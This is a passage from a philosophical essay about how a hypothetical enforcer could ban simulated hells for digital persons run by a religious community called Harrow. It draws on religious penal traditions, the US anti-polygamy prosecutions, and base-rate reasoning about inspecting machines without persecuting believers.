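The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Letter to the Bishops regarding the new revision of number 2267* (2018) argues that the revision develops earlier teaching without contradicting it, because earlier governments had worse prisons and understood punishment differently. Some Catholics, including the philosopher Edward Feser, doubt this, since the older texts allowed execution in principle and the new one appears not to. Francis changed the teaching itself, whereas the rabbis kept the death penalty in the law but prevented its use. An enforcer may hope that Harrow's theologians will someday change their teaching too, but it may not require them to.

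The same Catechism still teaches that hell exists and is eternal. A Catholic may therefore believe that a murderer will suffer forever if he dies unrepentant, and also that no human judge may sentence him to death. The two beliefs are consistent because only God judges the soul, and because the prisoner should have as long as possible to repent. The second reason would be awkward for Harrow's elders, because their copies would have unlimited time to repent but could not benefit from doing so.

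### What the enforcer could offer

These traditions suggest five substitutes for inflicting punishment. Harrow could use several at once, and each would preserve a different part of its doctrine.

| Substitute | Precedent | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a verdict without carrying it out | The rabbis' capital law, Brunei's moratorium | The law, the trial and the public judgment of what the offender deserves | Any punishment beyond the disgrace |
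| Leaving the punishment to God or an afterlife | Romans 12:19, the deaths that Heaven sends | The full severity of the penalty and the certainty that nobody escapes | The community's own part in it |
| A symbolic rite | The execution ritual in the Mishnah, burning in effigy | The public lesson and the horror of the sin | The offender's pain |
| Exclusion from worship | Excommunication, exile in the Talmud | The purity of the congregation and its authority over members | Any hold on people who don't mind leaving |
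| Voluntary penance | Repentance in Islamic law, which can cancel a hadd penalty | Real suffering that the offender accepts as just | Power over the unrepentant |

Recording a verdict needs more care than the table suggests, because someone may carry it out later. Makkot 1:10 provides that if a condemned man escapes, any court that hears two witnesses testify to his conviction shall execute him. A digital person could live long enough for an engineer to find the verdict and be willing to carry it out. The elders may write down the offence, the evidence and their opinion that the man deserves endless fire, but they should not keep a copy of his mind in the file.

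Leaving punishment to God raises a difficulty that no earlier theologian had to consider. Most believers expect sinners to be judged when they die, but a digital person need not die, and the enforcer forbids Harrow to delete him. The elders could complain that the enforcer is keeping murderers from God's judgment. Believers in a last day, when God judges the living as well as the dead, can answer that the murderers will be judged then. A God who can send a snake can presumably also damage a computer. The elders are not allowed to help him, however, so if a condemned man's machine caught fire, the enforcer would have to investigate it like any other fire.

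Symbolic rites are the easiest to abuse by accident, since an effigy made from a scan of the sinner's brain could be the sinner. A picture or a figure that feels nothing is safer. Pictures have long been used this way. In 1553 Michael Servetus, a Spanish theologian who denied the Trinity, escaped from prison in Vienne, and the Catholic authorities there burned his effigy along with his books. They would have burned him if they had caught him, and Protestant Geneva burned him four months later.

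The rabbis' rite was gentler because it existed mainly in writing. They described an execution in detail. A man stands at the courthouse door with a handkerchief, and a rider waits at a distance for his signal, so that the court can stop the stoning if new evidence appears. Scholars have studied the procedure ever since without anyone having to be condemned. A community can keep much of its law by thinking carefully about how it would judge a sinner.

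Ansel, who killed his neighbour, would still face serious punishment under such an arrangement. Harrow could confine him for as long as the cap allows and expel him from worship. It could record that he deserves the fire, burn his picture on the anniversary of the murder and pray for God to carry out the punishment. Ansel could ask for penance, and he might pay the victim's family, since the Islamic law of homicide allows them to accept money instead of retaliation.

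### Why a retributivist will not be satisfied

A strict retributivist would say that all of this falls short of justice, because the community records that punishment is deserved but doesn't carry it out. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant argues that if the people of an island agreed to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in prison, or share in his guilt. He holds that the execution is due even though it would no longer serve deterrence or safety.

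The precedents do not remove this objection. The rabbis, Gomaa and the Vatican all found reasons within their own traditions not to carry out punishments, although outside pressure sometimes helped, as it did when the Mormon church gave up polygamy. Harrow's scripture may contain no such reason. If so, the ban would override the central demand of its doctrine, and the enforcer should not pretend that effigies and prayers meet that demand.

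The ban may relieve the part of the elders' distress that concerns duty. Gomaa's rule about conditions implies that nobody sins by failing to do what he cannot do. Harrow's elders cannot light the fire while a far stronger power prevents it, so they may be blameless before God. But this comforts only someone who worries about his own disobedience. The retributivist worries that Ansel is not suffering, and he will want to know why the enforcer is entitled to prevent that suffering.

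One reply is that a man may deserve to suffer without any particular person having the right to make him suffer. Sanhedrin 37b tells of Rabbi Shimon ben Shatah, who chased a man into a ruin and found him holding a bloody sword over a dying victim. Shimon told him that one of the two of them must be the killer, but that he could not put him to death because the Torah requires two witnesses to the act. He left the punishment to God, and a snake bit the man before they had gone anywhere. Shimon did not doubt the man's guilt or what he deserved, but he lacked the authority to punish him.

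This reply is sound, since it may be good for a miser to lose his money without anyone being entitled to rob him, but it does not show that Harrow's tribunal lacks the authority that Shimon lacked. The elders will say that God appointed them. Even Locke, who denied churches the use of force, thought that anyone may punish breaches of natural law where there is no government. The enforcer must answer that no office includes a power to torment, which is a moral claim, not a neutral one about jurisdiction. The story also depends on the snake, and an atheist who wants the wicked to burn does not expect one. He thinks that if the community may not punish Ansel fully, nobody ever will.

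Another reply is that judges make mistakes. Ali nearly executed an innocent butcher who had confessed. If Harrow's tribunal condemned 10,000 people and was right 999 times out of 1,000, about ten innocent people would burn. Because their sentences would never end, no one could compensate them afterward. Gomaa quoted the caliph Umar ibn Abd al-Aziz, who would rather pardon wrongly a thousand times than punish wrongly once.

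The risk of error is a good reason to avoid irreversible penalties, but it cannot justify a complete ban by itself. Prisons hold some innocent people, and few of us would close them all. Harrow could also reduce the risk in ways that Ali could not. If its machines recorded everything a digital member did, the facts of a murder might be beyond dispute, and the elders could ask the enforcer itself to check them. Doubt would remain about how responsible the murderer was and whether any crime deserves endless suffering. Muslim jurists counted such moral doubts too, but a tribunal that has no doubt on either point will not be persuaded by the fact that others do.

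The last reply is that a common ban on such punishments helps keep peace among rival creeds. A rule that let Harrow torment people for offences against its religion would let every other community do the same for theirs, and many of them would regard Harrow's elders as heretics. Catholic and Protestant authorities both condemned Servetus to burn, and in the same years Catholic courts were burning Protestants as heretics. Harrow's missionaries, its exiles and any member who moves to a neighbouring community are safer under a common ban than they would be if every community could punish heresy. The elders can accept the ban without giving up any of their beliefs about sin.

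This reply is probably the most likely to persuade them, but it protects the prisoner only as a side effect. The enforcer already keeps communities from seizing each other's people, so Harrow could torment its own members without endangering anyone else's. A retributivist may also refuse to trade justice for safety, as Kant would require of his islanders. The enforcer therefore has to rely on the prisoner's claim not to be tormented, which does not depend on whether his judges had authority, whether they convicted the right man or whether the neighbours are at peace. A retributivist who thinks Ansel gave up this claim when he killed will not accept the argument. He will go on believing that the enforcer is protecting an injustice, and he must remain free to say so.

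## Enforcing the ban without policing belief

Harrow's elders will go on preaching that Ansel deserves the fire, so the enforcer will always have some reason to suspect them of inflicting it. The longest real test of a government in that position is the American campaign against Mormon polygamy, which began in 1862. It stopped the church from performing plural marriages, but it also punished many people who had never married more than once. Polygamy among willing adults is far less serious than torment, so the campaign is better evidence about how to enforce a ban than about what to ban.

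### An unused law becomes a thousand convictions

The 1862 Act, the bigamy law that George Reynolds broke, also forbade any religious corporation in the territories to hold real estate worth more than $50,000. Almost nobody enforced the Act for two decades. Driggs, in *The Prosecutions Begin* (1988), explains that prosecutors had to prove that a marriage ceremony had taken place, which was almost impossible, and that Mormons dominated Utah's courts. Congress moved the trials to federal judges in 1874. Reynolds lost his appeal in 1879, but President Hayes still called the law a dead letter.

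In 1882 Congress made polygamy easier to prosecute by passing the Edmunds Act, which made it a crime for a man to live with more than one woman. This crime, called unlawful cohabitation, carried up to six months in prison and a fine of up to $300. The Act also barred polygamists from voting, holding office and serving on juries in polygamy cases. The jury ban extended to anyone who merely believed polygamy was right. According to St. George News (2023), an estimated 14,000 polygamists lost the vote because they would not swear they were obeying the law.

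Angus Cannon, a church leader in Salt Lake City, was the test case for the new crime. Three of his wives had separate apartments in his house, and he ate with each about a third of the time. His lawyer offered to prove that Cannon had stopped sleeping with them when the Act passed, but the judge excluded the evidence. Cannon received the maximum sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in December 1885 that a man was guilty if he lived and ate with two women and presented them as his wives, whether or not he had sex with them. (Cannon was a poor example of compliance, since he had married a fourth wife in October 1884.)

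Utah's judges had explained that Congress was attacking the pretence of marriage, not ordinary lewdness. A man with a secret mistress was therefore fairly safe, while a man who openly supported two wives he had married in 1858 went to prison. Congress reduced this difference in treatment in 1887 by making adultery and fornication crimes. By then the offence had shifted from a second wedding to the appearance of a second marriage, mainly because weddings were hard to prove.

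Convictions rose from 55 in 1885 to more than 200 in 1887. Driggs cites a federal prosecutor's report of 970 convictions and 106 acquittals in Utah between 1885 and 1889, a conviction rate of 90%. The report also lists $103,435.91 in fines and forfeitures. Those figures cover all federal offences in the territory. The church counted 1,300 members imprisoned for polygamy and related offences by 1890.

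The campaign was also hard on the women and children it was supposed to protect. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Antipolygamy Legislation* describes pregnant women who went into hiding to avoid having to testify against their husbands, and children who lived under false names. The church has an interest in telling the story this way, but the law gave these families good reason to hide. Under the Edmunds–Tucker Act of 1887, courts could compel plural wives, though not lawful wives, to testify against their husbands, and prosecutors could jail reluctant witnesses until the trial. The act also took the vote from every woman in Utah, including those with no connection to polygamy.

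### Losing the vote for belonging to a church

Idaho went further by requiring voters to swear that they were not polygamists, did not teach or encourage polygamy, and belonged to no organisation that taught it as a duty of membership. Samuel Davis took the oath although he was a Mormon. He was not charged with polygamy, but in September 1889 a jury convicted him of conspiring to register unlawfully, and the judge fined him $500, with up to 250 days in jail if he did not pay.

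In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Davis v. Beason* (1890), Davis's lawyers argued that Idaho could not take the vote from a man who had committed no crime because of what his church taught. They also pointed out that the oath covered only organisations that taught crime as a duty or practised polygamy as a rite. Members of a gang that existed purely for murder would have kept the vote if the gang did not teach murder as a duty. A century later, the Court struck down Hialeah's ban on animal sacrifice for a similar fault, because it targeted religious killing and left comparable secular killing alone.

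The Court ruled unanimously for Idaho. Justice Stephen Field quoted *Reynolds* at length to show that government may punish religious practices, but Davis had not practised anything. Field reasoned that polygamy was a crime and that anyone who taught or advised it was aiding the crime. He then accepted, with hardly any argument, that a member of a church that taught it could be treated like the teacher. The same reasoning would let an enforcer punish everyone who sits in Harrow's pews. Lyman's *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)* describes Idaho's law as disfranchising people for simply believing in the doctrine. The oath actually asked about teaching and membership, but a believer who wanted to vote had to leave his church.

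Later judges undid both steps. *Brandenburg* protects people who advocate a crime unless they are inciting someone to commit it immediately. In *Scales v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed the government to punish membership of a revolutionary party only if the member was active, knew of its plans for violence and intended to help carry them out. In *Elfbrandt v. Russell* (1966), the Court struck down an Arizona loyalty oath because the oath covered members who did not share an organisation's illegal aims.

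The Court finally addressed *Davis* itself in *Romer v. Evans* (1996), a case about gay rights in Colorado. The majority wrote that *Davis* was no longer good law to the extent that it let a state deny people the vote for advocating a practice. It added that denying people the vote because of their status would have to pass strict scrutiny and would very probably fail. In dissent, Justice Scalia defended other parts of *Davis* but agreed that the part about advocacy was no longer good law. Idaho's voters had removed similar wording from their constitution in 1982.

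### Taking the church's property

The 1887 Act also dissolved the church's corporation and told the Attorney General to seize its real estate above the $50,000 limit. The Act exempted parsonages, burial grounds and buildings used only for worship. The government estimated that the church held about $2 million in real estate and $1 million in other property.

Three months after *Davis*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *The Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints* (1890). Justice Joseph Bradley applied an old rule that if a charity's purpose becomes illegal, the state may use its money for a similar lawful purpose, such as schools. But he counted preaching polygamy among the church's illegal purposes, and complained that its missionaries were spreading the doctrine in many countries. Chief Justice Melville Fuller replied that Congress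 could wipe out polygamy with a criminal code but could not confiscate property just because its owners might have committed crimes. Field, who had written *Davis*, joined this dissent.

Congress returned the church's personal property in 1893 and its real estate in 1896. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints* notes that lawyers now consider the 1887 Act unconstitutional.

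### The Manifesto and the scripture that stayed

These rulings probably did more to end polygamy than the prison sentences. After *Davis*, members of Congress introduced a bill to extend Idaho's rule to Mormons elsewhere. Lyman reports that James Blaine, a leading Republican, held it back on condition that the church change its position. In June 1890 the church's leaders quietly forbade new plural marriages in the United States. Federal officials, unaware of this, reported forty or more new ones, and some were looking for a way to take the church's four temples.

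Wilford Woodruff, the church's president, then issued a public statement, the Manifesto, in which he denied most of these reports and promised to urge members to obey the law. The church accepted it on 6 October 1890. Woodruff said that God had inspired him. He had resisted heavy pressure before, but a colleague recorded that the announcement seemed the only way to keep the temples.

Several leaders told one another that they would keep living with their existing wives, and the church needed a firmer ban in the early 1900s. But it never removed the doctrine from its scripture. As Embry (1994) notes in *The History of Polygamy*, the revelation on plural marriage is still Section 132 of the Doctrine and Covenants, which now also contains the Manifesto. The enforcer wants something close to this from Harrow.

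Penalties on a whole church seem to have worked, but an enforcer that can stop a machine without the elders' help has much less need for them. The federal government needed the church's cooperation because it could not watch every household in Utah, and the people it meant to protect mostly did not want rescuing. The penalties also worked only on the main church, and believers who rejected the Manifesto formed their own, more secretive communities.

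### Short Creek and the change of 2020

One of those communities was Short Creek, on the border between Arizona and Utah. Before dawn on 26 July 1953, about a hundred Arizona police officers and soldiers entered the town of roughly 400 people and took nearly everyone into custody, including 263 children. More than 150 of the children could not return to their parents for over two years. The men who pleaded guilty received only probation, and Governor Howard Pyle, who had ordered the raid, lost the next election.

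Utah then took the eight children of Vera and Leonard Black, who lived on its side of the border, and returned them in 1956 only after Vera promised to obey the polygamy laws and to teach her children to do the same. A court may reasonably ask someone to promise to obey the law, but Utah attacked the doctrine by requiring her to change what she taught at home before she could get her children back.

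Texas made a similar mistake in 2008, though with better reason to worry, when it treated every family on a polygamous sect's ranch as guilty of abuse. Officials removed more than 400 children after a caller claimed to be a teenage girl being abused there. The call was a hoax, and within about two months Texas courts ordered the children returned because the state had not shown that the sect's beliefs put every child there in danger. But the officials were right that people at the ranch were hiding crimes. Some of the men had abused girls, and juries later convicted several of them, including the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs.

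In 2020 Utah reduced bigamy among consenting adults from a felony with up to five years in prison to an infraction with a maximum fine of $750. It kept felony penalties for bigamists who use threats or fraud, or who also commit crimes such as child abuse. The bill's supporters argued that fear of prosecution kept victims from going to the police. The enforcer can use the same reasoning to protect an engineer or a neighbour who reports a simulated hell after first helping to conceal it, though a milder penalty for the hell itself would make no sense.

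### Searching machines without reading minds

A hell for digital persons would be harder to detect than polygamy was in Utah, where marshals could count the wives in a household. It might run on private machines, or inside the mind of one digital believer, as mind crime. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society will need to govern what happens on any hardware able to house digital minds, including private computers. They suggest something like child protection services, because a mind inside a computer could suffer without anyone outside knowing.

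A digital person's thoughts run on hardware, so searching a digital member's machine means searching her mind, whereas police can search her human neighbour's house without reading his thoughts. The enforcer could avoid some of this unfairness by regulating capacity and inspecting only systems large enough to run another person beyond their registered occupants. Bostrom and Shulman think that significant consciousness needs a good deal of computation, so a human brain, or a digital mind of about the same size, probably has no room for a second person who can suffer. The limit would have to count memory as well as speed, because a slow system with enough memory could still run a captive person very slowly.

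That still leaves many systems to inspect, and the enforcer has four main ways to do it.

| Method | What it misses | Whom it may wrongly accuse | What it learns about the innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the hardware | Encrypted processes and hidden machines | People whose unfeeling figures look like victims | Everything, unless the inspector forgets |
| A check that returns only yes or no | Kinds of suffering that its designers did not foresee | A fixed share of everybody checked | One answer per question |
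| Complaints by victims | Prisoners who cannot call, or whose makers designed them not to | Targets of hoaxes and grudges | Whatever the caller reveals |
| Inspection on evidence | Hells that leave no trace outside | People whose ordinary habits look suspicious | A great deal, but about few people |

Inspecting everything is the most thorough method and the most dangerous. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector with full access that reports only whether it found a crime and then deletes its memories of the search. Its code could be public so that anyone can check it, though Harrow might reasonably doubt its own ability to spot a trick in code written by a superintelligence. For treaties between parties that distrust each other, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less capable side design the software and the more capable side inspect it. If Harrow can write a good enough inspector,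 perhaps with other communities, the enforcer could check it for loopholes. Nobody could do much about machines that encrypt their work so well that the inspector cannot read it, except limit their size.

A check that returns only yes or no needs less trust, but its privacy depends on the question. "Is anyone here suffering beyond the limits in the schedule?" is about conduct, while "Does anyone here want the wicked to burn?" is about belief. The number of questions also matters, because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2^20). The enforcer should therefore publish one question and ask nothing else.

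Relying on complaints protects privacy best, and the enforcer could require the owner of every machine that houses digital persons to give each of them a way to contact the outside that the owner cannot block. But a prisoner whom Harrow had paused, or designed to love the fire, would never use it. The Texas case also shows the harm a false complaint can do when officials act on it against a whole community.

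Police usually act on evidence, as they did in the undercover operation that caught the New Jersey rabbis. Evidence of a hell might include unexplained power use, missing scans of condemned members, or the account of an engineer who left. An enforcer should not search anyone for doctrine alone, because people who can expect a search after every sermon are not free to preach. This holds even though communities that preach about building hells are probably somewhat more likely to build one, and searching them more often would probably catch more offenders. A recorded plan to start a machine could justify a search, since it concerns an act. Under this rule, some hells will run for longer before anyone finds them. Random inspections of all large systems, including those of the games company and the secular prison, would shorten that delay without singling out believers.

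### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose the communities run a million private processes large enough to hold a suffering person, and ten of them are hells, which the ban forbids. The enforcer has a check that flags 99% of hells and clears 99% of everything else.

On average, the check flags 9.9 of the ten hells. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 innocent processes, or about 10,000. The chance that a flagged process is a hell is therefore 9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9), or about 0.1%. An official who raided on every alarm would raid about a thousand innocent people for each guilty one. Running the check every day would produce more than 3.5 million false alarms a year.

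| | Checking everything once | Checking the flagged processes again | Checking only 1,000 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes checked | 1,000,000 | about 10,010 | 1,000 |
| Hells among them | 10 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Hells flagged | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Innocent processes flagged | about 10,000 | about 100 | 9.9 |
| Chance that an alarm is true | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

The last column is based on the optimistic assumption that good evidence has already narrowed the search to 1,000 processes and that all ten hells are among them. It still shows that the same check is far more useful when there is some reason to suspect the people it examines. To do as well on all million processes, the check would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent process in 100,000.

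The figures in the second column are based on the assumption that errors are independent, so that an innocent process flagged once is no more likely than any other to be flagged again. That may well be false, because a check trained to recognise torment could mistake a digital believer's meditation on hell for the real thing every time. The false alarms would then fall mostly on Harrow's worshippers, and a neutral check for suffering would in practice penalise prayer. The enforcer should follow the first check with one that works differently, and publish how many false alarms each community receives.

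The response to an alarm matters more than the number of alarms. Ten thousand raids would be intolerable, but the enforcer could pause each flagged process for a few seconds while a second check runs, and restart it automatically if that check finds nothing. The pause would stop any torment at once, and an innocent person would miss only a few seconds of the outside world. An inspector should examine a process only if both checks flag it, and only the inspector's findings should lead to an arrest.

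### Who should answer for a hell

If an inspector finds a hell, the people who knowingly ordered, built or ran it should be criminally liable. The test in *Scales* fits them well. A member who gave money to Harrow and believes in the fire has not intended to help with this crime, and neither has a technician who kept the cooling system running without knowing what it cooled.

Harrow may also be responsible as an institution. If its tribunal ordered the burning and its treasury paid for it, the community should give up the machines that ran the hell and pay for the victims' recovery. It should also accept outside control of its remaining large systems for a fixed period. These measures repair the harm and remove the means of repeating it. Seizing the house of worship would do neither, and would punish members who had opposed the tribunal.

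Bostrom and Shulman raise a serious objection to relying on individual punishment. Someone could create minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group's cause, and the threat of prison would not deter such minds. They suggest that sanctions might then have to target the group's goals or the makers of these minds. A Harrow elder could, for instance, create a jailer who ran the hell and then went gladly to prison for it. The enforcer should punish the elder. If nobody can identify the maker, it can take control of the machines on which such minds are made. It should not punish the group for its goal, because Harrow's goal might be to see the wicked burn, and its members are allowed to hope for that.

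### Signs that enforcement has become persecution

Utah and Idaho went wrong gradually, through measures that each had a practical excuse. Several warning signs appeared along the way, and the enforcer should watch for the same ones:

- Officials ask what people believe before letting them vote, sit on a jury or hold office, as the 1882 Act did with jurors.
- People who have not committed the act lose rights, as Davis did in Idaho and all women did in Utah.
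- The offence spreads from the act to its appearance because the act is hard to prove. In Cannon's case, having dinner became evidence of a crime.
- Outsiders do much the same thing and go free.
- The penalties threaten places of worship, or parents can recover their children only by changing what they teach them.
- The supposed victims hide from the police. Prisoners in a real hell would be glad of an inspection, so if digital members flee whenever inspectors arrive, the enforcer is probably frightening people who needed no rescue, or punishing those who come forward.
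- Searches and false alarms fall mostly on one faith, while the hells turn up elsewhere.

The last sign is the easiest to measure. The enforcer should publish the number of searches, alarms and confirmed hells for every community, so that Harrow's elders can compare their figures with the games company's.
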